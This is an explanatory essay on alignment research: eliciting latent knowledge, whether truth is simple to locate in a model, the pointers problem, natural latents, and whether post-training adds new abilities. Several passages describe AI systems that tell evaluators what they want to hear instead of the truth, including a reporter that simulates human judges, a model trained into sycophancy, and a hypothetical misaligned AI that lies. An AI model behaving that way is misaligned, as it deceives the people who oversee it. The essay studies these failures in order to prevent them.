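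Two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describe the extremes. The first is about models that earn the highest possible score under every change of circumstances, with an evaluator who rewards whichever answer they think is most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model could learn to predict, every such model simulates the evaluator. This corresponds to unlimited data, where simplicity no longer matters. The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some models over others that score equally well.

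That condition matters a great deal because the pointing view assumes that training favours some concepts over others. If networks tend to learn simple rules and truth is a simple rule, perfect labels might be enough in practice. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes their setting easier than the real one in that respect.

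### Whether truth is the simpler rule

Whether a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator depends on the predictor. To answer a question about the diamond, the translator only has to find the diamond's location in the predictor's representation, whereas the simulator needs a model of how a person reasons about footage. The size of that model depends only on the person, but the translation gets longer as the predictor gets bigger and its concepts get further from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as something like individual atoms, the instructions for finding a diamond among them could be longer than a description of how people reason about footage.

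Christiano and colleagues thought penalising the reporter for computation was more promising, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, but this approach runs into a similar problem. In one counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owners are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A reporter penalised for computation could therefore do less of it by stopping once it had worked out what people would believe.

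In 2022 Christiano and Burns discussed how likely truth was to be simple in practice. Christiano accepted Burns's claim that a prompt full of correct answers to superhuman questions should elicit more correct answers. He thought it was unclear whether "report the truth" is a simpler rule than "use everything you know to give the answer that minimizes the loss" (the error score that training tries to reduce). If truth is a direction in the model's activations, honest reporting is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. But Christiano did not see why a model that understood things people don't would represent sentences about those things so simply. Burns expected truth in future models to look much like sentiment in current ones, and asked what made the two cases different.

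Their estimates were fairly close. Burns gave the hypothesis a 75–80% chance, and Christiano gave it better than even odds, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Christiano was more worried about systems that never learn from human text, such as programs that play Go. The two also disagreed about how much avoiding labels helps. Christiano thought that if truth was simple enough for an unsupervised search to find, ordinary training with a preference for simple rules should find it too.

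For a pretrained language model, the comparison may be closer than in the vault example. Such a model can select a ready-made concept of human opinion just as it can select truth, so the window in Wentworth's argument could be very short or absent. The pointing view depends on ready-made concepts being easy to select, and this applies to the wrong concepts too.

### Finding the last few bits

Burns hoped to choose among a model's truth-like features without labels, and suggested testing them on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature that tracks what a human would say should be close to 50/50 on these questions, because humans don't know the answers, while a feature that tracks the model's own belief should be confident. If those are the only two candidates, this difference is enough to choose between them.

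The test wouldn't work on the vault, where a person who sees the diamond on camera is confident and wrong. It needs questions that people know they can't answer, such as hard problems in mathematics. The feature it selects there will work on the vault only if the model uses the same feature for truth about theorems and truth about diamonds. Confidence is also a poor substitute for truth, because people hold firm opinions about many things they don't understand. A feature for "what an overconfident expert would say" would pass the test easily.

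Burns gave a rough sketch of another proposal, for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. The honest feature and this second one disagree exactly when the imagined system lies. To lie deliberately, the system has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the activity behind its own answers than from the activity behind the honest ones. This might identify a liar, but it would not identify a human simulator, which gives wrong answers because the imagined person is mistaken and so doesn't keep track of the errors. The method could also fail if the honest feature draws on activity that represents what liars tend to say.

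Both tests assume a short list of candidates. A critic of Burns's argument described how the list could be astronomically long. Suppose a model stores each of *d* facts on its own axis, with a true statement at one end and its negation at the other. A direction that gets every fact right behaves like truth, but so does a direction that reverses any selection of them, because a statement and its negation still come out opposite. That makes 2^*d* directions, or eight for three facts. The critic thought it more realistic that models would store facts in groups, such as things one political party believes and the other doesn't, and guessed there might be hundreds of independent groups. Another commenter objected that a network cannot compute more features than its parameters have room for. That limits the features a network builds, but a search over directions can also return any combination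 of them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test in Burns's search method.

Each group of facts needs its own bit, and people can't supply that bit for groups beyond human knowledge. If they could answer questions about every group, even a few hundred bits would require only a modest number of labels.

Gao reports a more general argument by Burns that specifying truth must take few bits. A list of correct answers to questions that humans cannot answer would separate truth from human opinion, so truth takes no more bits to specify than the list does. Gao's example of such a question was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Gao accepts the argument but doubts that it helps much, because a rule with a short specification can still be extremely hard to find and can require a very large network to carry out. People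 can now add mathematical answers to the list, since a computer-checked proof provides a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but facts about diamonds and vaults rarely come with proofs.

### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues introduced evaluation-conditioned training in 2026 as a way to train on flawed feedback. Each training prompt describes whoever is judging the answer, including how their feedback is flawed. After training, the prompt describes a better judge than any described in training, and the model has to infer what that judge would reward. The hope is that the model will attribute the flaws in its training data to the earlier judges and not reproduce those flaws.

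Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each article with its slant. They then asked the model for articles under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the pairs of articles even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop that occurred without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues warn that Haiku, a model from the same family, may have favoured its style.

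The other experiment rewarded flattery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* measured how easily the judge could be swayed. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its level. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label for *s* = 0. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. In six of the nine training runs behind that average, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

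This is good evidence that describing the judge can bring out an ability that flawed rewards leave unused, since the model could presumably already add single digits. It is weaker evidence about judges who are always wrong in the same way. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it, so about half of the training range rewarded honesty. The model had to extend a trend in its rewards, whereas in the vault no judge anywhere in the range would notice the fake screen.

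The method also requires developers to know what is wrong with their judges. They can label a judge as easily swayed or politically slanted, but they cannot describe a blind spot nobody has discovered. They could instead ask for answers that would satisfy a perfect, all-knowing judge, but Gao's objection applies again, because the model may take this to mean the judge people imagine when they write those words.

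## The objection that the wanted concept may be missing or divided differently

A model that confuses truth with human opinion still has both concepts, so a well-chosen label could in principle separate them. A more basic worry is that the model may have no concept that matches what people want. Training does not reveal when the concept is missing. It adjusts the model to fit the labels as well as possible, and often the easiest way to do that is to strengthen the closest available concept. A close substitute will agree with most of the labels, and possibly with the label on every example people can check.

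### Four kinds of mismatch

The model may not have the wanted concept. For example, a language model whose training text stops in 1900 would have no concept of damaging the ozone layer, because nobody had discovered the layer by then. If a chemist labelled carbon tetrachloride and methyl bromide as damaging to ozone, and alcohol and ammonia as harmless to it, the model could fit these labels with a concept it does have, "contains chlorine or bromine". It would then wrongly label table salt as damaging and nitrous oxide, an anaesthetic already in use by 1900, as harmless. Nitrous oxide damages the ozone layer although it contains neither element.

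A concept can also be present but too coarse, because a model is unlikely to learn finer distinctions than its training rewards. A model that learns to predict business contracts needs to track whether each party agreed, but may seldom need to track whether a party had any real choice. If people then train it to recognise free consent using ordinary sales and leases, the concept "agreed" fits every label, but it also covers a contract signed at gunpoint.

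Sometimes a model's categories divide the world differently from people's. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses the example of depression. People talk about it as a single underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI could understand all these problems and the links between them without having a variable for depression. If people asked it to cure depression, it might aim for the nearest thing it could represent, such as making people believe their depression had gone.

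The Othello network described earlier is a real but mild example. It represents stones as belonging to the player to move ("my stone") or to the opponent, not as black or white. If someone labelled black stones only in positions where Black was to move, "my stone" would fit every label but would be wrong about every stone whenever White was to move.

Finally, a model may have the right concept but no link between it and language, as Burns feared might happen in future language models. Burns had in mind the board-game system MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself. MuZero must track something about what makes a position strong, but its training included no sentences, so nothing connects what it tracks to a question in English. If someone joined MuZero to a language model and trained the pair on positions that ordinary players can judge, the language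 model could answer questions about them from what it had read about Go, without ever using MuZero's judgement.

A close substitute for the wanted concept is hard to catch by testing. If the two differ on one case in 1,000, a test on 300 random cases will miss the difference about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), and it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it. If they differ only on cases that people cannot judge, more testing will not reveal the difference.

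A model may be able to assemble a missing concept from parts it already has, but this takes more bits to specify than a substitute it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the substitute takes 10 bits and the right combination of parts takes 50. If the learner allows for 1% of labels being wrong, each correct label that contradicts the substitute counts log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, against it, so seven such labels outweigh the 40-bit difference. If the two concepts disagree on one case in a thousand, finding seven takes about 7,000 random labels. Someone who knows where they disagree needs only seven labels because they can choose those cases deliberately, as Diogenes is said to have done when he brought a plucked chicken to Plato, who had defined a human as a featherless biped.

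### Values and the world-model they belong to

An ontology is the set of categories a mind or model uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching a predictor's ontology to a human one "ontology identification". They study it in a simplified setting, where the predictor is a network of variables connected by probabilities and the only difficulty is finding how those variables correspond to human concepts.

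A different ontology does not by itself make translation hard. In the vault example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A translator can search the points for the diamond, then look up which of the person's options covers that point.

Christiano and colleagues describe several mismatches that would be harder to bridge. An AI might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, though they think such a deep difference in physics is unlikely. It might instead forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without ever considering what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's categories are neither more nor less detailed than human ones and may not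 even look like categories to a person. In 2021 they could recognise some of the structures inside large language models but could not make sense of much of what they saw. They thought ontology identification could account for anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty in their problem.

Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis supports the pointing view, also explained how that view could fail for values. *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer and do not directly observe. For example, people infer a friend's happiness from a smile, but they want the friend to be happy whether or not they ever find out. In statistical terms, happiness is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Wentworth's "pointers" connect variables like this in a person's head to whatever they refer to in the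 world.

Suppose an AI tries to learn people's values by asking them to rank possible worlds based on pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, and most of the pictures show no sign of it. People rank that world as highly as a peaceful one, and rank only worlds where mass graves appear in the news low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

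The obvious remedy, having the AI pursue what people value rather than their impression of it, assumes that the variables in people's heads correspond to something outside them. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Demski extends the example to people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop the rules too and live for pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted anyway. They would not trust their first reaction, and an AI could not tell from a perfect translation of the word "ghost" which reaction to prefer.

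Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the human model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own model, the things people value may not be defined in it. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results doesn't avoid the problem, because people would have to predict the consequences using their own model. Some actions may not fit into that model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval one.

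Demski doubts that translation is quite the right goal, since even the best available translation may be bad. People could instead ask whether they have good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track the thing they care about. A patient might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for work on depression to recognise it better than the patient can, even though the psychiatrist thinks about it in different terms. This kind of trust doesn't require a shared variable. However, people would have to judge an AI's expertise in a subject it understands better than they do, and the AI might not have a record of success like the psychiatrist's record of successful treatments.

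One commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it combined two separate problems. In the commenter's example, people talk with an alien about human happiness until both sides agree on exactly what the word refers to, but the alien may still not care whether humans are happy. The commenter suggested calling this the motivation problem, and considered it very different from the problem posed by a child who believes in ghosts. Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist inside an AI, people must know which ones they are, or have some other way to single them out, before they can build a training signal that refers to them. On this account, the pointers problem includes both whether a concept exists and how to single it out.

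The commenter's distinction is useful even if both problems belong under one name. When labels select the wrong concept, pointing has failed, and better labels or a better learning method may fix it. If the model lacks the right concept, better labels can help only by teaching the model that concept, which removes the efficiency that makes pointing attractive.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

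Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects mismatches to be common among the concepts that alignment needs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth summarises this position as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis, with AI ontologies that are alien "at least in the places which matter". Wentworth says that changing this assumption alone brings the rest of his own picture of AI close to Yudkowsky's.

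Yudkowsky's comment on the essay is less sweeping than that summary. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's concepts will noticeably resemble human ones where they help predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. The resemblance should be weaker for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and weakest for concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, Yudkowsky thinks an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because "easiness isn't in the environment" and the AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort.

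This would explain why the evidence about trees is encouraging, even though we can learn little about values from it. A tree affects the light, the ground and the birds around it in the same way no matter who is watching, so different learners have the same reason to represent it. But whether an explanation is easy depends on who has to follow it. The same is true of many things people want from an AI, including clear answers, cautious plans and harmless side effects.

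One reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find easy or difficult, and need some concept of this to predict what people write. The argument is stronger if the AI uses one set of concepts to predict people and another to make its own plans. Training it to make plans that are "easy to understand" could then select a concept from the second set, such as taking few steps to compute, which would agree with human judgement as long as the plans were short.

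### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the problem mathematically. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
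- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the idea, gives an example with two pictures. One artist draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because they can be seen in either picture and, once they are known, neither picture provides any further information about the other.

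In the smallest version of this example, each set of lines is a single coin flip. The first picture is then (g, p) and the second is (g, q), where g is the green flip and p and q are the purple ones. If Alice's variable is g, Bob can always work it out from his own variable, provided that his also satisfies mediation. He might use g itself, the whole first picture or the whole second picture, all of which contain g. Suppose instead that Alice uses the whole first picture, (g, p). This satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second picture does not reveal p. If Bob uses only g, he cannot recover p, so he is missing part of Alice's concept.

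This holds in general, by the theorem. Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts of the world share. Λ is part of that information because it is redundant, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that natural latents are the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could always use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

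The theorem also covers variables that meet the conditions only approximately, since few things in the world meet them exactly. If Bob's variable fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by ε₂ bits, then Bob's remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Alice's variable is whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. Bob's variable is the coin's bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. His remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable is therefore at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

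The bound is much less helpful when a concept leaves few traces. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no fact affects just two observations, each of which is wrong about it 10% of the time. A single observation leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the fact, so the theorem limits Bob's uncertainty only to 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which rules out very little. With 1,000 observations in two groups of 500, either group would determine the fact almost perfectly. Trees and dogs leave many traces, but whether somebody felt respected in one conversation may leave only two or three.

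The theorem also guarantees less than what the pointing view requires. It shows that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but not that the translation is short or simple. Bob could use X₁ in full detail, just as the molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains all the facts about trees. Alice's concept would then be present in Bob's model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could find it or a few labels could select it. For that, Wentworth and Lorell rely on two less formal arguments, which are plausible but not part of the proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited room to pass information along will tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must not depend on any single input will tend to track it.

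The theorem's assumptions may also fail for values. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but the reason to worry about a superhuman AI is that it predicts things people cannot. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier essay by the same researchers, shows that nearly identical predictions may not be enough. In its example, a channel is supposed to copy a million random bits from one end to the other. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the other that it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits by the usual measure, but the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message while the second agent's contains nothing.

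Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that the two agents have very different beliefs about the world, and that people and language models probably differ less. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses in mind, each with its own concepts, and use evidence to choose between them. The essay partly repairs the problem by constructing the latents differently. The agents still disagree about how likely each value of their variable is, but their views of what each value implies about the channel differ by only about 100 bits. Even so, the example is a reason for caution about values, because one short piece of evidence, such as proof that there are no ghosts, can change which concepts are worth having.

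Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts, and Bob's variables must account for everything those parts have in common. The parts are easy to choose for a gas, because any two well-separated regions both reveal the temperature. It is much less clear which parts of the world would each reveal whether a society is fair. Some distributions have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The happiness of ghosts falls far short of these conditions. If it makes no difference to what people observe, no observation can reveal it, and if people think it does make a difference, their predictions will not match the AI's.

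The theory may still help more with values than this suggests. On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth pointed out that people care about things like trousers, windows and trees, not about fluctuations in quantum fields. If the ingredients of human values are mostly natural abstractions, an AI has far fewer possible values to choose from, even if "human values" as a whole is not a natural abstraction. People would still have to specify how the ingredients combine, which takes more information than pointing at a single concept but much less than starting from nothing.

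### Whether understanding language settles the matter

Many people think language models have made these worries obsolete. To predict human text, a model has to learn the categories people write in, whatever other categories it also uses. Its pretraining is almost entirely practice at working out what people mean and what they will write next. It even learns concepts that match nothing in the world, such as vampires and unicorns. If so, people can describe what they want in English instead of searching the model for the right variable. One commenter on *The Pointers Problem* gave the example of asking a robot to pass the butter. A language model controlling the robot will work out that this means the butter on the table, not some other butter further away.

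This argument conflates two kinds of understanding. One is the ability to predict how people will use a word and react to it. The other is the ability to apply the word to the same things people would, including things they have never seen. Training on text clearly produces the first kind, but Gao's point about convincing fakes is a reason to doubt that it always produces the second. Suppose someone asks an AI for a fusion power generator. The AI may have a deep theory of fusion in which a generator is whatever extracts energy most efficiently, while the person assumes that a generator has safety features. Both would use the word the same way in nearly every conversation.

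The reply from language is strongest against the worry that a concept is missing. A large language model probably contains any concept that people write about often, so the chemist's problem with the ozone layer is rare for everyday concepts. The problem could still arise with ideas that nobody has had yet, and an AI that does original science will need some of those. People would have no words or labels for them, so they might not notice what was missing.

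Coarse concepts also become less of a problem, because people write about difficult distinctions as well as easy ones. Lawyers have written extensively about what makes consent free, and a model trained on their arguments will learn that a signature is not enough. But text only contains distinctions that somebody has already drawn. If an AI finds a way to influence people that lies between persuasion and coercion, its concept of consent may be too vague to cover that case. The human concept may be equally vague there, in which case the model has learned it correctly, but people have not yet decided what should count as consent.

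The argument is much weaker where a model divides a subject into different categories than people do. A model can talk about depression exactly as people do and still use a different set of variables to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. Its human vocabulary then helps people only if something connects that vocabulary to those variables. Asking in English will select the human concept, including the mistakes people make when they apply it, and leave the more accurate knowledge in the other variables unused. Pretraining provides some of the connection, since a model trained on both medical data and patients' own accounts can predict each better by relating it to the other. Experiments are needed to show how strong the connection is, and it probably varies a lot from one field to another.

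Knowledge with no link to language should be rare in a model that has learned only from text, but it becomes more likely when a model also learns by trial and error. A system rewarded for designing faster computer chips may discover principles that no engineer has written down, and its rewards do not depend on whether it can put those principles into words. Like MuZero, it would then have knowledge with no link to language, although it could discuss chip design in fluent English. That fluency could make the problem harder to spot, because when people asked why a design worked, the system could give a convincing answer from the textbooks it had read.

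## The view that training builds new abilities and concepts

The pointing view assumes that post-training mostly selects from what a model learned in pretraining. If post-training also teaches new abilities and concepts, findings about the pretrained model are a less reliable guide to the finished one. How much it teaches depends heavily on the method. Fine-tuning on a few good examples seems to add little. Reinforcement learning involves far more practice, and evidence since 2025 suggests that it can add some abilities, mostly new combinations of existing skills.

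### From a thousand examples to a few hundred bytes

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the assumption its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches style and format. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, mostly from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning. People who compared answers to 300 test prompts rated this model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The model also did better than one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

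Many of the prompts asked for help such as advice, recipes or travel plans, where being clear and friendly matters a lot. Later tests on harder tasks were less favourable to the hypothesis. Critics found that performance often kept improving with much more training than the hypothesis seemed to allow. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as what a model could learn by retraining only its output layer. This knowledge was not enough for school mathematics.

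Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose because nobody had defined "knowledge". They replace it with the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T when it can use a model θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a few new weights. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

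Without help, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Higher scores required much larger programs. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, when it scored 58.4%. After SmolLM3's developers post-trained it, its best score was 82.8%, and short programs came close to that. Post-training therefore made good performance easier to reach and also raised the best score found. Part of that rise may come from practice, because the post-training data included this benchmark's own training problems.

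Counting bits measures a program's length but not its running time, so it can miss learning that comes from computation. A program containing the rules of Go and a learning algorithm can be very short, yet if it runs for long enough it can produce a superhuman player without any pretrained model. A short program shows that little information came from outside, but the ability may still have been built while the program ran. Reinforcement learning is the obvious example, since it uses little information from people and a great deal of computation.

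### Whether practice makes new problems solvable

In the kind of reinforcement learning developers use for mathematics and programming, a model attempts each problem several times and an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it can only learn from its own answers.

To find out whether this teaches anything, researchers give the model from before training many attempts at the same problems. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

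pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised the per-attempt chance to 60% would make the model look as if it had gained a new ability, although it could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several Qwen and Llama models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models, which had only gone through pretraining, overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, average accuracy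 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solvable in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Post-training could still teach, however, since a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base version at every number of attempts.

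By contrast, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that produced some of the trained models Yue and colleagues used, reported a lead of 13 to 30 percentage points over the base model that persisted up to 128 attempts. Supporters of longer training also argued that the models in these tests had not been trained for long enough. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a project, ProRL, in which prolonged training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, though progress stalled on others.

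A fall in pass@256 can also hide real gains. If training makes ten problems solvable and fifteen others unsolvable, the total falls even though the model has learned to solve something new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, the trained model outperformed the base model at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks.

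The most lopsided result comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model could solve 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The earlier version had already been fine-tuned on examples, so this isn't a comparison with a purely pretrained model. The gap between the two versions also narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, and the earlier version would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

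### What counts as new

Giving the base model more attempts cannot fully settle whether training built a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion as solving a problem that the base model could never solve, however many times it tried. Taken literally, this makes expansion almost impossible, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A useful test therefore needs a practical limit on attempts, and the result can depend on that limit.

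*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the simple steps from which a model builds long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, so training may not have added any concepts, but the model can now regularly solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before.

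The gains depend on the model already having some relevant ability. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), researchers pretrained small models on two simple operations. Models that had never seen the operations combined scored 0% on the combination, and reinforcement learning did not help. It did help when pretraining had included even a few combined examples. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found the same barrier in a path-finding task. The model learned nothing from four training methods on a version where it never succeeded, but all four worked on an easier version where it began with a success rate of about 20%. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also ran controlled experiments and found gains at 128 attempts only on tasks slightly beyond what pretraining had covered.

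Partial credit can sometimes get a model past this barrier. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming puzzles that a model never solved completely. The model made some early progress when it was rewarded for each test its program passed, but it still produced almost no complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 training steps before the model learned the task. A pass@k test at the start would have suggested that the task was beyond the model, and a test halfway through would have suggested that training was failing.

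Finding a new kind of solution appears to be harder than combining familiar ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different strategy from the one the model had practised.

Since then, models trained partly in this way have solved open mathematical problems, so they can reach results that nobody had written down. We can't tell from this whether they used new concepts, because a new proof can consist of familiar steps in a new order. A fair test would give the pretrained version the same problems and a comparable number of attempts. In software work, many improvements look like the model finishing tasks it could already mostly do. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs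 by a model before its reinforcement learning and found that the median run had already passed 86% of the required tests.

Researchers still disagree about how to reconcile these conflicting results. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes them to primacy bias, the tendency of early training to influence later learning too much. The evidence seems good enough to reject the claim that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among solutions a base model would readily find. It supports a narrower claim, that new abilities mostly develop from ones the model can already use occasionally or in part.

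### How well features survive post-training

A model can gain an ability without gaining a concept, so researchers have also compared activations before and after post-training. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each of a model's activations from only a few of them. If a dictionary learned from the base model also rebuilds the post-trained model's activations well, the two models probably represent text in similar ways.

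A dictionary learned from a base model usually also works on the chat model trained from it. The 2024 post *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* tested this by replacing a chat model's activations with versions rebuilt from the base model's dictionary. In Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the chat model then predicted text about as well as it did with its own dictionary. But in Mistral, the base dictionary accounted for only 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own. The method failed on an early Gemma model and on a small share of activations that were unusually large.

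Post-training can also teach a model to use an existing feature in a new way. Models trained to reason often backtrack, stopping to revise what they have just written. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction, computed from the base model's activations, that triggers backtracking when researchers add it to the reasoning model but not when they add it to the base model. The concept was therefore decodable before training, but the model began using it to backtrack only afterwards.

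*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning models mainly learn when to use mechanisms their base models already have. In its hybrid system, the base model writes the text, and signals from the reasoning model determine when to apply directions for different kinds of reasoning. This is not a fully direct test of reuse, because the researchers optimised those directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next words, and the optimisation could have supplied something the base model lacked.

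A crosscoder looks for additions more directly. It learns one dictionary for two models together, with a separate version of each feature for each model, and researchers compare the sizes of the two versions:

share = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same Qwen models on the same data, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Under both methods, most features had a share around 0.5, which means that both the original and trained models have them. A share near 1 means that only the trained model has the feature. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training.

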